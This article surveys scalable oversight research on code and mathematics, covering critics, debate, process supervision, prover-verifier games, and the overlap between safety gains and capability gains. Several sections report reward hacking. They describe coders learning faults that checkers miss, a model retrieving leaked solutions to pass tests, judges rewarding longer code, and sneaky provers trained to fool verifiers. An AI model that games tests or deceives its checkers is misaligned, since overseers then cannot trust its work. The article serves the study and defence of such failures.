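# Scalable oversight methods that also make AI models better at coding

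## Supervising programs that people cannot fully check

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that aims to keep supervision of AI systems reliable when their work is too hard, or too plentiful, for people to check unaided. Much of the recent work concerns computer programs. Large language models now write more code than human reviewers can read carefully, and even careful reviewers miss some faults. Researchers have responded with tools that help people find faults or that find them without people. Developers can also train models against several of these tools, and the models then write better programs. People therefore dispute whether the work counts as safety research or ordinary product improvement, and it may well be both.

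### How a model learns to program

A model that writes programs (a *coder*) usually goes through three stages of training, described in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). First, in pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of programming languages from enormous collections of source code. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it imitates worked examples, each pairing an instruction with a good answer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

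The score can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where paid raters compare or grade the model's answers. Raters cannot grade every attempt in a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the grades. They then use those predictions as the score when training the coding model.

The score can also come from unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the correct one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, gives a score of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise. Each score still requires starting an isolated machine and running a test suite after an attempt that may take hundreds of steps. The developers used only about 4,000 tasks. *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces the test runs with a reward model, and notes that earlier attempts to do so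 suffered from unstable training and *reward hacking*, where a coder scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward.

Commercial developers use both kinds of signal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes a coding model trained with reinforcement learning to write code that matches human style and preferences, and to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

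### A fault that passes its tests

Neither signal measures correctness itself. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give a small example from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer amounts to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
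    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, and Python sets do not preserve order. A hurried reader who sees the call to `sort` can easily miss the fault. The benchmark's tests don't catch it either. In the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the shared elements are 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, or nothing at all, and Python happens to return these small neighbouring numbers in ascending order. With two copies of the list 6, 8, 1 as input, the function returns 8, 1, 6 in standard Python.

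The coding benchmark HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764 by generating new tests, then re-ran 26 models. Pass rates (the share of tasks for which the submitted program passes the hidden tests) fell, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set. Some of the benchmark's own reference solutions were also found to be wrong.

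Larger benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-Bench consists of real repair tasks from software projects, with tests written by the projects' developers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that some of these tests never run the code that the repair touches, while others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

More tests would catch the sorting fault, but testers will not write a test for a danger they have not thought of. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, which is also true of a path in "/safedir-old".

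Even careful raters cannot be relied on to catch every fault in a program. The contractors who wrote code critiques for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per example, but they still sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes bad ratings caused by haste and inattention as a tractable problem. But people also judge difficult work poorly when they have all the information and plenty of time, and the paper classes that limit as fundamental. A coding model trained on such ratings can learn to produce the faults that raters overlook.

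### What counts as scalable oversight

Scalable oversight goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used the term "scalable supervision" for cases where an objective takes too many resources to evaluate frequently. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Code raises both problems. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's work, Trębacz (2025) says that people's ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

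Researchers have proposed several kinds of methods. Here, a *checker* is any model that judges a program. A *critic* is a checker that writes comments on the program, and a *verifier* is one that gives it a score or a verdict.

- **Assisted critique.** A critic points out problems in a model's answer and a person uses the comments to judge it. Recursive reward modelling repeats the trick, so that people supervise the critic with a critic's help as well.
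- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human or a weaker model, which picks the winner. The experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews found judges more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce training rewards.
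- **Process supervision.** The supervisor marks each step of a model's reasoning, where ordinary training marks only the final answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence from mathematics that this can work better.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A strong model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it ends up better than its teacher. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this attractive for both capability and safety.
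- **Amplification.** People, or models under their supervision, answer the easier parts of a hard question, and the combined answers serve as a training signal for the whole.

None of these is a complete solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises work from 2025 that compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate did best, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

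How widely companies use such methods depends on what counts as one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a written account with the same title as the talk, describe an AI reviewer that examines every proposed code change inside OpenAI. The two statements are consistent only if "protocol" means something like debate and excludes an AI reviewer that comments on code.

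### Testing oversight while experts can still mark the answers

A method for supervising systems beyond human expertise is hard to test because nobody can grade the results. Bowman and colleagues address this with *sandwiching*, an approach Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary participants must then get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only grade it at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and a lot of unreliable material. If the participants fail, the researchers revise the method and run the exercise again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because with a stronger system there will be no expert to point out mistakes.

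In their own, simpler trial, participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained as a helpful assistant. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

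| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who conversed with an unreliable assistant did much better than they or the assistant could alone, though not as well as experts. The trial included only eight people, four per task, after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The design needs participants who lack something the model has, but excluding strong participants also makes it harder to detect cases where the model doesn't help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which no one supervising a superhuman system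 would. They were also overconfident as a group. On the MMLU questions where the group vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

The definitions behind the experiment matter more to the dispute over code than the scores do. Bowman and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, would make it perform well. They call it *misaligned* if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks. They therefore take the higher scores of the human-model teams as preliminary evidence that the model was misaligned to some degree. Under these definitions, successful oversight has to appear as better performance on the task. Because there is no separate measure of safety, a reader who sees only the accuracy scores cannot tell whether a system is better supervised or more capable.

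### Why researchers turned to code

Earlier experiments on debate mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. McAleese and colleagues describe this as a toy setting that was useful at the time. They moved to code because it is one of the most important and economically valuable uses of language models.

Code also suits the experiments. Running a program often settles whether a bug is real. Researchers can also plant bugs. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written answers and record them, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find. Planted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than the ones people catch in a model's ordinary output, so a critic's score on them does not directly show how well it finds ordinary bugs. Plenty of programmers are available to grade the results,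 and Trębacz adds that developers already use and trust code review. But she reports that the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to tell whether a review comment was correct when they had not written the code.

Finding a fault may also take less work than avoiding one. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting a proposed one usually needs only a few well-chosen checks. This helps both supervisors with limited time and people training coding models, since an accurate checker that takes little compute can supply the training score, and its contribution to training can be calculated. OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, though Trębacz and colleagues keep these separate from the reviewer that engineers see.

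### Tax and externality

*Alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The worry is that a high tax will discourage developers from doing so. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested for a performance tax by prompting models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one set of evaluations, on models fine-tuned for code, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but made those with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. The tax is negative when the safer method also performs better, as researchers have claimed for process supervision in mathematics.

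A *capability externality* is a gain in general ability that safety research produces as a by-product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) illustrates the idea by comparing two models with a baseline, model A. Model B scores higher than A on a safety measure but is no more able in general. Model C scores higher than A on both safety and general ability. It is harder to tell whether C makes anyone safer, because a more able system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. The paper does not treat ability as bad in itself, but it recommends that researchers report both measures. One of its examples of a safety goal with this side effect is training on users' preferences for tasks such as code generation. The reason it gives is that "users prefer smarter models".

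The same result can thus be both a negative tax and a capability externality. If a coding model makes fewer mistakes because a critic helped to train it, its developer has sacrificed no performance, which should speed adoption. The model may also be a Model C. The two terms still differ in scope, because the tax concerns performance wherever the safer method applies, while the externality concerns general ability, and a gain on one kind of programming task may not extend to others.

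*Safetywashing* (2024) gives blunt versions of the arguments for and against scalable oversight, under a heading that calls both sides' arguments dubious. The argument for it is that nobody could otherwise tell whether a superhuman system was writing subtly malicious code, while the argument against it is that getting superhuman systems to do what people want is just "late-stage capabilities" work. To get further, one has to know why better supervision so often yields better programs. One also has to know whether an oversight method is *separable*, meaning that its safety benefit remains when researchers compare systems of equal general ability, or that people can use the method without raising general ability at all.

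## Why a better checker makes a better programmer

Checking programs can lead to better ones in four ways. The coder can write several versions, and a developer can keep the one the checker rates highest (selection). The coder can rewrite its program after reading the checker's comments or the output of a failed test (revision). A developer can train the coder with reinforcement learning, using the checker's verdict as the score. Finally, one model can learn both to review programs and to write them. Because both skills share the same weights, practice at reviewing may change how the model writes.

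Selection and revision work with a *frozen coder*, one whose weights stay fixed. The coder itself does not improve, but the coder and checker together produce better programs. Training on verdicts and sharing weights both change the coder, so it keeps its gains even if the developer later removes the checker.

### An invented example

Suppose a coder writes a correct program 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 programs, the checker accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 faulty ones. Someone who uses only accepted programs therefore gets a correct one 66% of the time (27 out of 41), more than twice the coder's own rate.

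Now suppose researchers improve the checker so that it accepts only 5% of faulty programs. For every 100 programs checked, it now accepts 3.5 faulty ones instead of 14. That drop raises the share of faulty programs caught from 80% to 95%, which a safety team that wants an alarm would report. It also raises the share of accepted programs that are right from 66% to 89% (27 out of 30.5), which a product team that wants better code would report.

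The calculation is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds that an accepted program is correct are the coder's own odds (30 to 70) multiplied by the checker's acceptance rate for correct programs divided by its rate for faulty ones. That ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, for the original checker and 90/5, or 18, for the improved one. A checker that accepts correct and faulty programs equally often has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Strictness alone doesn't help either. If a checker accepts 9% of correct programs and 2% of faulty ones, an accepted program has the same 66% chance of being correct as with the original checker, but the coder has to write ten times as many programs to get one accepted.

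Selection also works only if at least one attempt is correct. If the coder makes eight independent attempts, this happens 94% of the time. Picking at random among the accepted attempts (or among all eight if the checker rejects them all) gives a correct program 65% of the time with the original checker and 84% with the improved one. Real attempts are not independent, because the same misreading of a problem may make all eight wrong. *SolidCoder* (2026), which checks programs by running them, found gains of 4.2 and 3.0 percentage points for two recent models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. On the harder problems of another set, APPS, the gains were only 1.4 and 0.7 points, since checking cannot fix a program built on the wrong algorithm.

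### Selection, revision and reward in practice

A coder at work doesn't have the hidden tests, so the checker is often a set of tests a model has written. CodeT has the model write both programs and tests, then chooses a program based on which programs and tests agree. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) applied CodeT to a model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing among eight programs raised the average score on five benchmarks from 30.18% to 38.97%, without changing the model's weights.

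Using tests to choose among a model's programs fails if the tests do not separate good programs from bad ones, or if the selection rule makes poor use of tests that do, as *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) points out. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the first problem. On TACO, a set of programming problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 5.63% with one attempt, and only 5.78% when its own tests were used to choose among 16 attempts.

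They then trained the model to write better tests. At first they rewarded any test whose expected output matched that of a known correct solution. Later they rewarded a test only if the correct solution passed it and a particular faulty program failed it. They also trained the model to write programs, and afterwards a single attempt succeeded 12.31% of the time. Using the model's own tests to choose among several attempts now raised that to 20.52%.

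Xu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program by taking the one that passes the most tests. Let α be the share of tests that wrongly fail a correct program, and let δ be the share that fail a faulty program while passing the correct one, measured for the faulty program that is hardest to expose. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of a wrong choice is at most (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2), provided δ is larger than α. The bound shrinks with more tests or a wider margin between δ and α, but it is loose. On LiveCodeBench, another benchmark of programming problems, the researchers used 32 programs and 32 tests, and the bound is then below 1 only when the margin exceeds about 0.46.

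Revision depends on the quality of the tests even more, because a wrong test can lead the coder to spoil a correct program. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured this with a frozen coder on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the tests given to the same coder | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| The same base model, untrained as a tester | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 65.3% |

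Tao and colleagues trained a tester and a coder separately. Training the tester raised the share of tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the known repair from the base model's 22.2% to 62.2%. The trained pair solved 72.6% of tasks, but most of the improvement came from the coder, which solved 68.3% without tests. The pair also used more computation than the original coder. Other researchers train a critic based on whether the coder's revised program works.

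In *ExecCritic* the tester never sees the coder's work and the coder cannot alter the tests, because a coder that overlooks a case when writing a program tends to overlook it again when testing. If a bug appears only with an empty list, for instance, the coder may repair the function for non-empty lists and then test it only on a non-empty list. In one task from the web framework Django, the first repair skipped a type check whenever a list was empty. The tester had written a test that exposed the mistake, and the coder corrected it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that two copies of one model can still misread a request in the same way.

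When a checker's verdict is used as a training score, the coder is rewarded for any faulty program the checker accepts. In the invented example, the original checker gives about one in three of its rewards to faulty programs, and the improved checker about one in nine. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) tested the simplest version of this training, in which developers fine-tune a coder only on programs that pass a set of tests. With 70,000 examples in each training set, programs that had passed harder tests aimed at edge cases produced a better coder than programs that had passed simple tests.

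Checking costs money, so OpenAI has studied how its code reviewer performs on different budgets. Checking every step may be unnecessary. In a preliminary study for *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost when its proposed actions were scored at every step. It solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost when only the final steps, 4% of the total, were scored.

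### When judging is easier than writing

All of this assumes that someone can build a checker that is better at judging code than the coder is at writing it. Often they can because, as Trębacz and colleagues noted, refuting a program usually takes less work than writing a correct one. The advantage shrinks when the checker has to certify that no fault remains, which no number of passed tests can prove, or when knowing the right output means solving the problem. Anyone can see whether a sorting function has put a list in order, but to check whether a program has found the shortest delivery route through forty towns, the tester needs to know the shortest route.

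Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that, for coding agents, reliably checking a solution is now harder than producing a sophisticated candidate solution, the reverse of the usual order. Their main reason is that the checker has to judge whether a program does what the user wanted. Users leave much of that unsaid, and often discover what they left out only when they see a wrong result.

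Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this for some kinds of checking. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on solving competition problems and writing computer-checkable proofs that their programs were correct. The best model wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems but produced proofs for only 13.82%, and it completed the whole process, from formal specification to proof, for 6.76%. But a proof is the most demanding kind of check, so these results do not show that finding bugs is harder than avoiding them.

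Ordinary tests also get weaker as problems get harder. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) retested model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests, using the judging system of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. The tests therefore wrongly accept programs most often on hard problems, where supervisors most need the checker.

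Models that judge code by reading it sometimes accept faulty programs and sometimes reject correct ones. Every model tested on *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) was much less accurate than on earlier benchmarks for judging, including one that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost mastered. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct programs, and that prompts asking for more explanation can make this worse. With one such prompt, GPT-4o (2024) accepted no faulty programs on two simple benchmarks but rejected more of the correct ones.

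A checker like that is more useful for selecting code than for alerting human reviewers, because the coder can try again after a false rejection, whereas a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. The equivalence in the invented example therefore holds for false acceptances but not for false rejections. In training, a false rejection instead penalises the coder for writing correct code.

### From finding bugs to avoiding them

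It seems natural that a model that learns to find bugs would also learn to avoid them. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this in code. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of exercise. In the writing exercises, the model wrote a program, and its score was the share of tests the program passed. In the judging exercises, it read another model's program and got a point for correctly calling it right or wrong. The researchers varied the mix of exercises but kept the total amount of data the same.

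| Training of the 4B model | Average over five coding scores |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| Writing only | 45.7 |
| 80% writing, 20% judging | 47.2 |
| 50% writing, 50% judging | 46.2 |
| Judging only | 44.5 |

Replacing a little of the writing practice with judging gave a higher average score than writing practice alone, but training only on judging did not improve the average. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to give verdicts drifts away from producing complete solutions, so the failure may come more from the form of its answers than from missing knowledge. The gains are small, and the researchers used scores on LiveCodeBench, one of the five measures, to choose which version of each trained model to keep. An 8B model showed a similar gain over writing alone, from 49.8 to 51.5.

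Two further results matter for the dispute over safety and capability. On four kinds of logic puzzle, the 4B model trained on the 80/20 mixture averaged 52.8%, compared with 48.8% after writing practice alone, so the benefit spread beyond code. Although training in criticism made the model a better coder, it did not make it a useful checker of its own finished work. The researchers had it write ten programs for each problem, judge each one 64 times, and submit the one with the most favourable verdicts, but this brought no improvement.

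Training a model to write tests seems to improve its coding more than training it to give verdicts. Xu and colleagues trained their 1.5B model in different ways and measured how many LiveCodeBench problems it solved in a single attempt. The untrained model solved 14.38%. Training only on writing tests raised this to 15.95%, training only on writing programs to 18.53%, and training on both to 20.63%. On both LiveCodeBench and TACO, training only on tests gave about two-fifths of the gain from training only on programs. Writing tests may help more than giving verdicts because a model can guess a yes-or-no verdict, but to write a useful test it has to work out what a correct program would return and where a faulty one would go wrong.

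The boldest claim that learning to check answers also improves solving comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes only to judge their own answers. Over six benchmarks, these models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, against 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained only to solve problems. The largest needed about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. For the smallest model, though, training to judge had only a small gain to match. On the benchmark MATH500, taking the majority answer from many attempts gave 52.2% before any training and 54.2% after training to solve.

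Chen and colleagues also report that the transfer is one-way, because learning to solve problems did little to improve judging. Results from their two smaller models support this, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, training to solve raised accuracy at judging another model's answers from 64.46% to 68.84%, nearly as high as the 69.50% from training to judge. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any of these findings hold outside mathematics.

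Practice at revision can also improve first drafts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model's first-attempt score on a set of hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7% after it was trained to improve its answers in response to feedback.

### When the coder learns what the checker misses

Training a coder against a checker changes the faults that the checker has to find. In the invented example, the coder might still be right 30% of the time after training, while the original checker catches only 40% of its faulty programs, down from 80%. Out of 100 programs, the checker would then accept 27 correct ones and 42 faulty ones, so only 39% of accepted programs would be right. The share of programs accepted would rise from 41% to 69%, which would look like progress to anyone who saw only the verdicts. The coder would have to be right 56% of the time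 to bring the share of accepted programs that are right back to 66%.

This is over-optimisation, in which further training raises an imperfect score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or gets worse. The checker's error rates can change even though the checker has not, because they depend on which coder wrote the programs, and different coders make different mistakes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports this dependence on the coder in critics trained to predict, partway through a task, whether a coding agent will succeed. When the checkers are human raters, over-optimisation can produce programs that mislead them.

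*The Verification Horizon* gives an example from the training of a commercial model. The Qwen Team want a training signal that is practical to use at scale, faithful to what users intend, and robust against a coding model learning to exploit it. They argue that existing signals usually meet two of these three requirements. Tests are easy to scale and fairly robust but cover little of what users want, while models acting as judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to use at scale.

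In their main experiment, the team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo on code repair tasks from GitHub, rewarding it for passing tests. They had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, because these might reveal the answer, and had cut network access for tasks that did not need it. The model still retrieved a copy of the solution in 4.32% of the attempts reviewed. Those attempts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall.

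The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and cuts the reward when it finds a known kind of shortcut. During training, a reviewing model checked new attempts for shortcuts the monitor did not yet cover, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-Bench, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

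| Share of attempts | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. In that model's training run, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in the run.

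Similarly, judges that looked at a web page's source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the coder wrote more and more. The team replaced them with a judge that operates the page in a browser and scores how it behaves. The coder's output then stayed at a steady length, and its test scores were higher. Fine-tuning another Qwen model on the best of four attempts at each task, as chosen by this judge, raised that model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

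The Qwen Team conclude from these cases that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" (the "policy" is the model in training). They say that developers must keep rebuilding the checker as the coder improves. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. That rules out a perfect checker, but a fixed checker could still be good enough for the programs a coder writes.

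The experiments support only the narrower claim that particular fixed rewards failed for one family of models. The repair experiment compares a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor, so it does not show how long an unchanged monitor would have stayed effective. The team also used the training monitor to determine which solutions counted as clean, so the 60.53% would include any solutions with shortcuts that neither the monitor nor the reviewing model recognised.

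An independent measure has to come from checks that played no part in training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides one by giving a coding agent visible tests that each exercise a single feature, and holding back others that combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that has built the features should pass both sets, but one that has only learned to satisfy the visible tests will do worse on the hidden ones.

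## Process supervision and prover-verifier games in mathematics

OpenAI tested two oversight methods on mathematics, where final answers are easy to mark, before researchers had tried such methods much on programs. In 2023, one team trained a checker on human judgements of every step in a solution, and the solutions it chose were more often right. In 2024, another team trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, which made the solutions somewhat less accurate.

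### Marking every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, to compare process supervision with outcome supervision. Under outcome supervision, a checker learns only whether each whole solution is right, usually from an answer key. Process supervision instead trains the checker on marks for each step. Someone marking the steps can reject bad reasoning even when it reaches the right answer, whereas an answer key would give that solution full credit.

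A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, putting each step on its own line. Paid labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if it was ambiguous (for example, technically valid but a poor suggestion). They knew the final answer but had no worked solution to compare with, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

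The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current checker, because the checker had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions in a similar way made each label about 2.6 times as effective.

The finished checker estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If ten steps each get 98%, the solution scores 82%. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%.

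To test the checkers, the researchers kept the solving model's weights fixed and had it write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Each checker then picked one solution per problem. They repeated the test on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, published after the model's pretraining data was collected, using 100 solutions per question.

| Percentage of problems solved | MATH | Recent exams |
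|---|---|---|
| Checker trained on steps | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Checker trained on outcomes | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Most common answer | 69.6 | 61.3 |

The step-trained checker's lead on MATH grew as it had more solutions to choose from. One problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solving model got this right about once in a thousand attempts, so about two of the 1,860 solutions would have been correct, and the checker chose a correct one.

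The checker also made mistakes that a hurried person might make. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with identical contents. The checker accepted a solution in which the model counted only one way to return each colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so the answer is 1/3.

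The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two checkers had learned from different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large checker replaced the human labellers and every new checker trained on the same solutions. The checkers trained on step labels still did better at every training set size. The researchers think this is because step labels show where the mistake is in a long solution, which a checker must otherwise infer from a single "wrong" mark.

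### Why OpenAI claimed a negative tax

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of these results, says that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". OpenAI argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward. OpenAI also found that the method gives better results, and hoped this would encourage others to adopt it.

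The experiment tested only the second part. The researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and reported no separate measure of safety, such as how often the reasoning in those solutions was sound or whether the checker helped people supervise a model. They based their case for the safety benefit on the method's design.

The solving model was also never trained on the checker's scores. OpenAI's announcement says it trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the paper says the researchers did not try to improve the solving model with reinforcement learning. They called that a natural next step and deliberately left it out. So the experiment couldn't show whether a model rewarded this way learns to reason in ways people endorse or learns which errors the checker misses.

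Lightman and colleagues cite some evidence for the safety part from an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, which found that process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' own smaller comparison also fits this, though it measured accuracy. In it, a checker trained on whole-solution marks did better when the marks came from the large checker, which could reject bad reasoning, than when they came from the answer key.

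The tax was negative only if one ignores the cost of the labels. Outcome labels for MATH are free given an answer key, while step labels required a large team of paid people. Lightman and colleagues reply that many harder tasks have no answer key, so a person marking a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway and might as well record where it is. They and OpenAI said that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

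### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) address a different worry, that a very capable model may give correct answers nobody can follow. Their example is a sorting routine written so compactly that a reader would struggle to check it, but their experiments used grade-school mathematics problems. They count a solution as *legible* to someone who accepts it when it is correct and rejects a similar-looking wrong one.

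OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that was first rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, began to solve each problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they made judging solutions produced after less training. The effect was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

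The alternative was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a small one, the *verifier*. In the main experiments, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover. Each round goes as follows.

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an answer key to tell them apart. In the first round, all the solutions come from the prover before any game training.
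2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. A sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round. Both models go back to their original weights, so the only thing that changes from round to round is what the verifier learns from.

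The prover's reward depends on V′, a solution's verifier score minus the average score of other attempts at the same problem. If V′ is positive, the prover receives +V′ when the solution fits its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −V′ when it does not. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, so neither role is rewarded for a solution that fails to convince the verifier.

Another version of the reward put correctness first and performed worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different writing styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise those styles instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward described above, a simple classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart in early rounds but not in late ones.

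As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The early solutions that succeeded had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single sentence wrongly turned into an equation. The researchers also trained separate provers only to fool the verifier, and these also took longer to succeed against later verifiers.

When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. Accuracy was high with a verifier as large as the prover, but the verifier did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, but they did not rule out poor training settings. If the result holds, the verifier in this game has to be weaker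 than the prover, but not by too much.

### The price of readability

The verifier stands in for a person, so the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The raters saw a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from different stages of training and were not told whether their judgements were right. After removing four raters who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, although the prover now solved many more problems.

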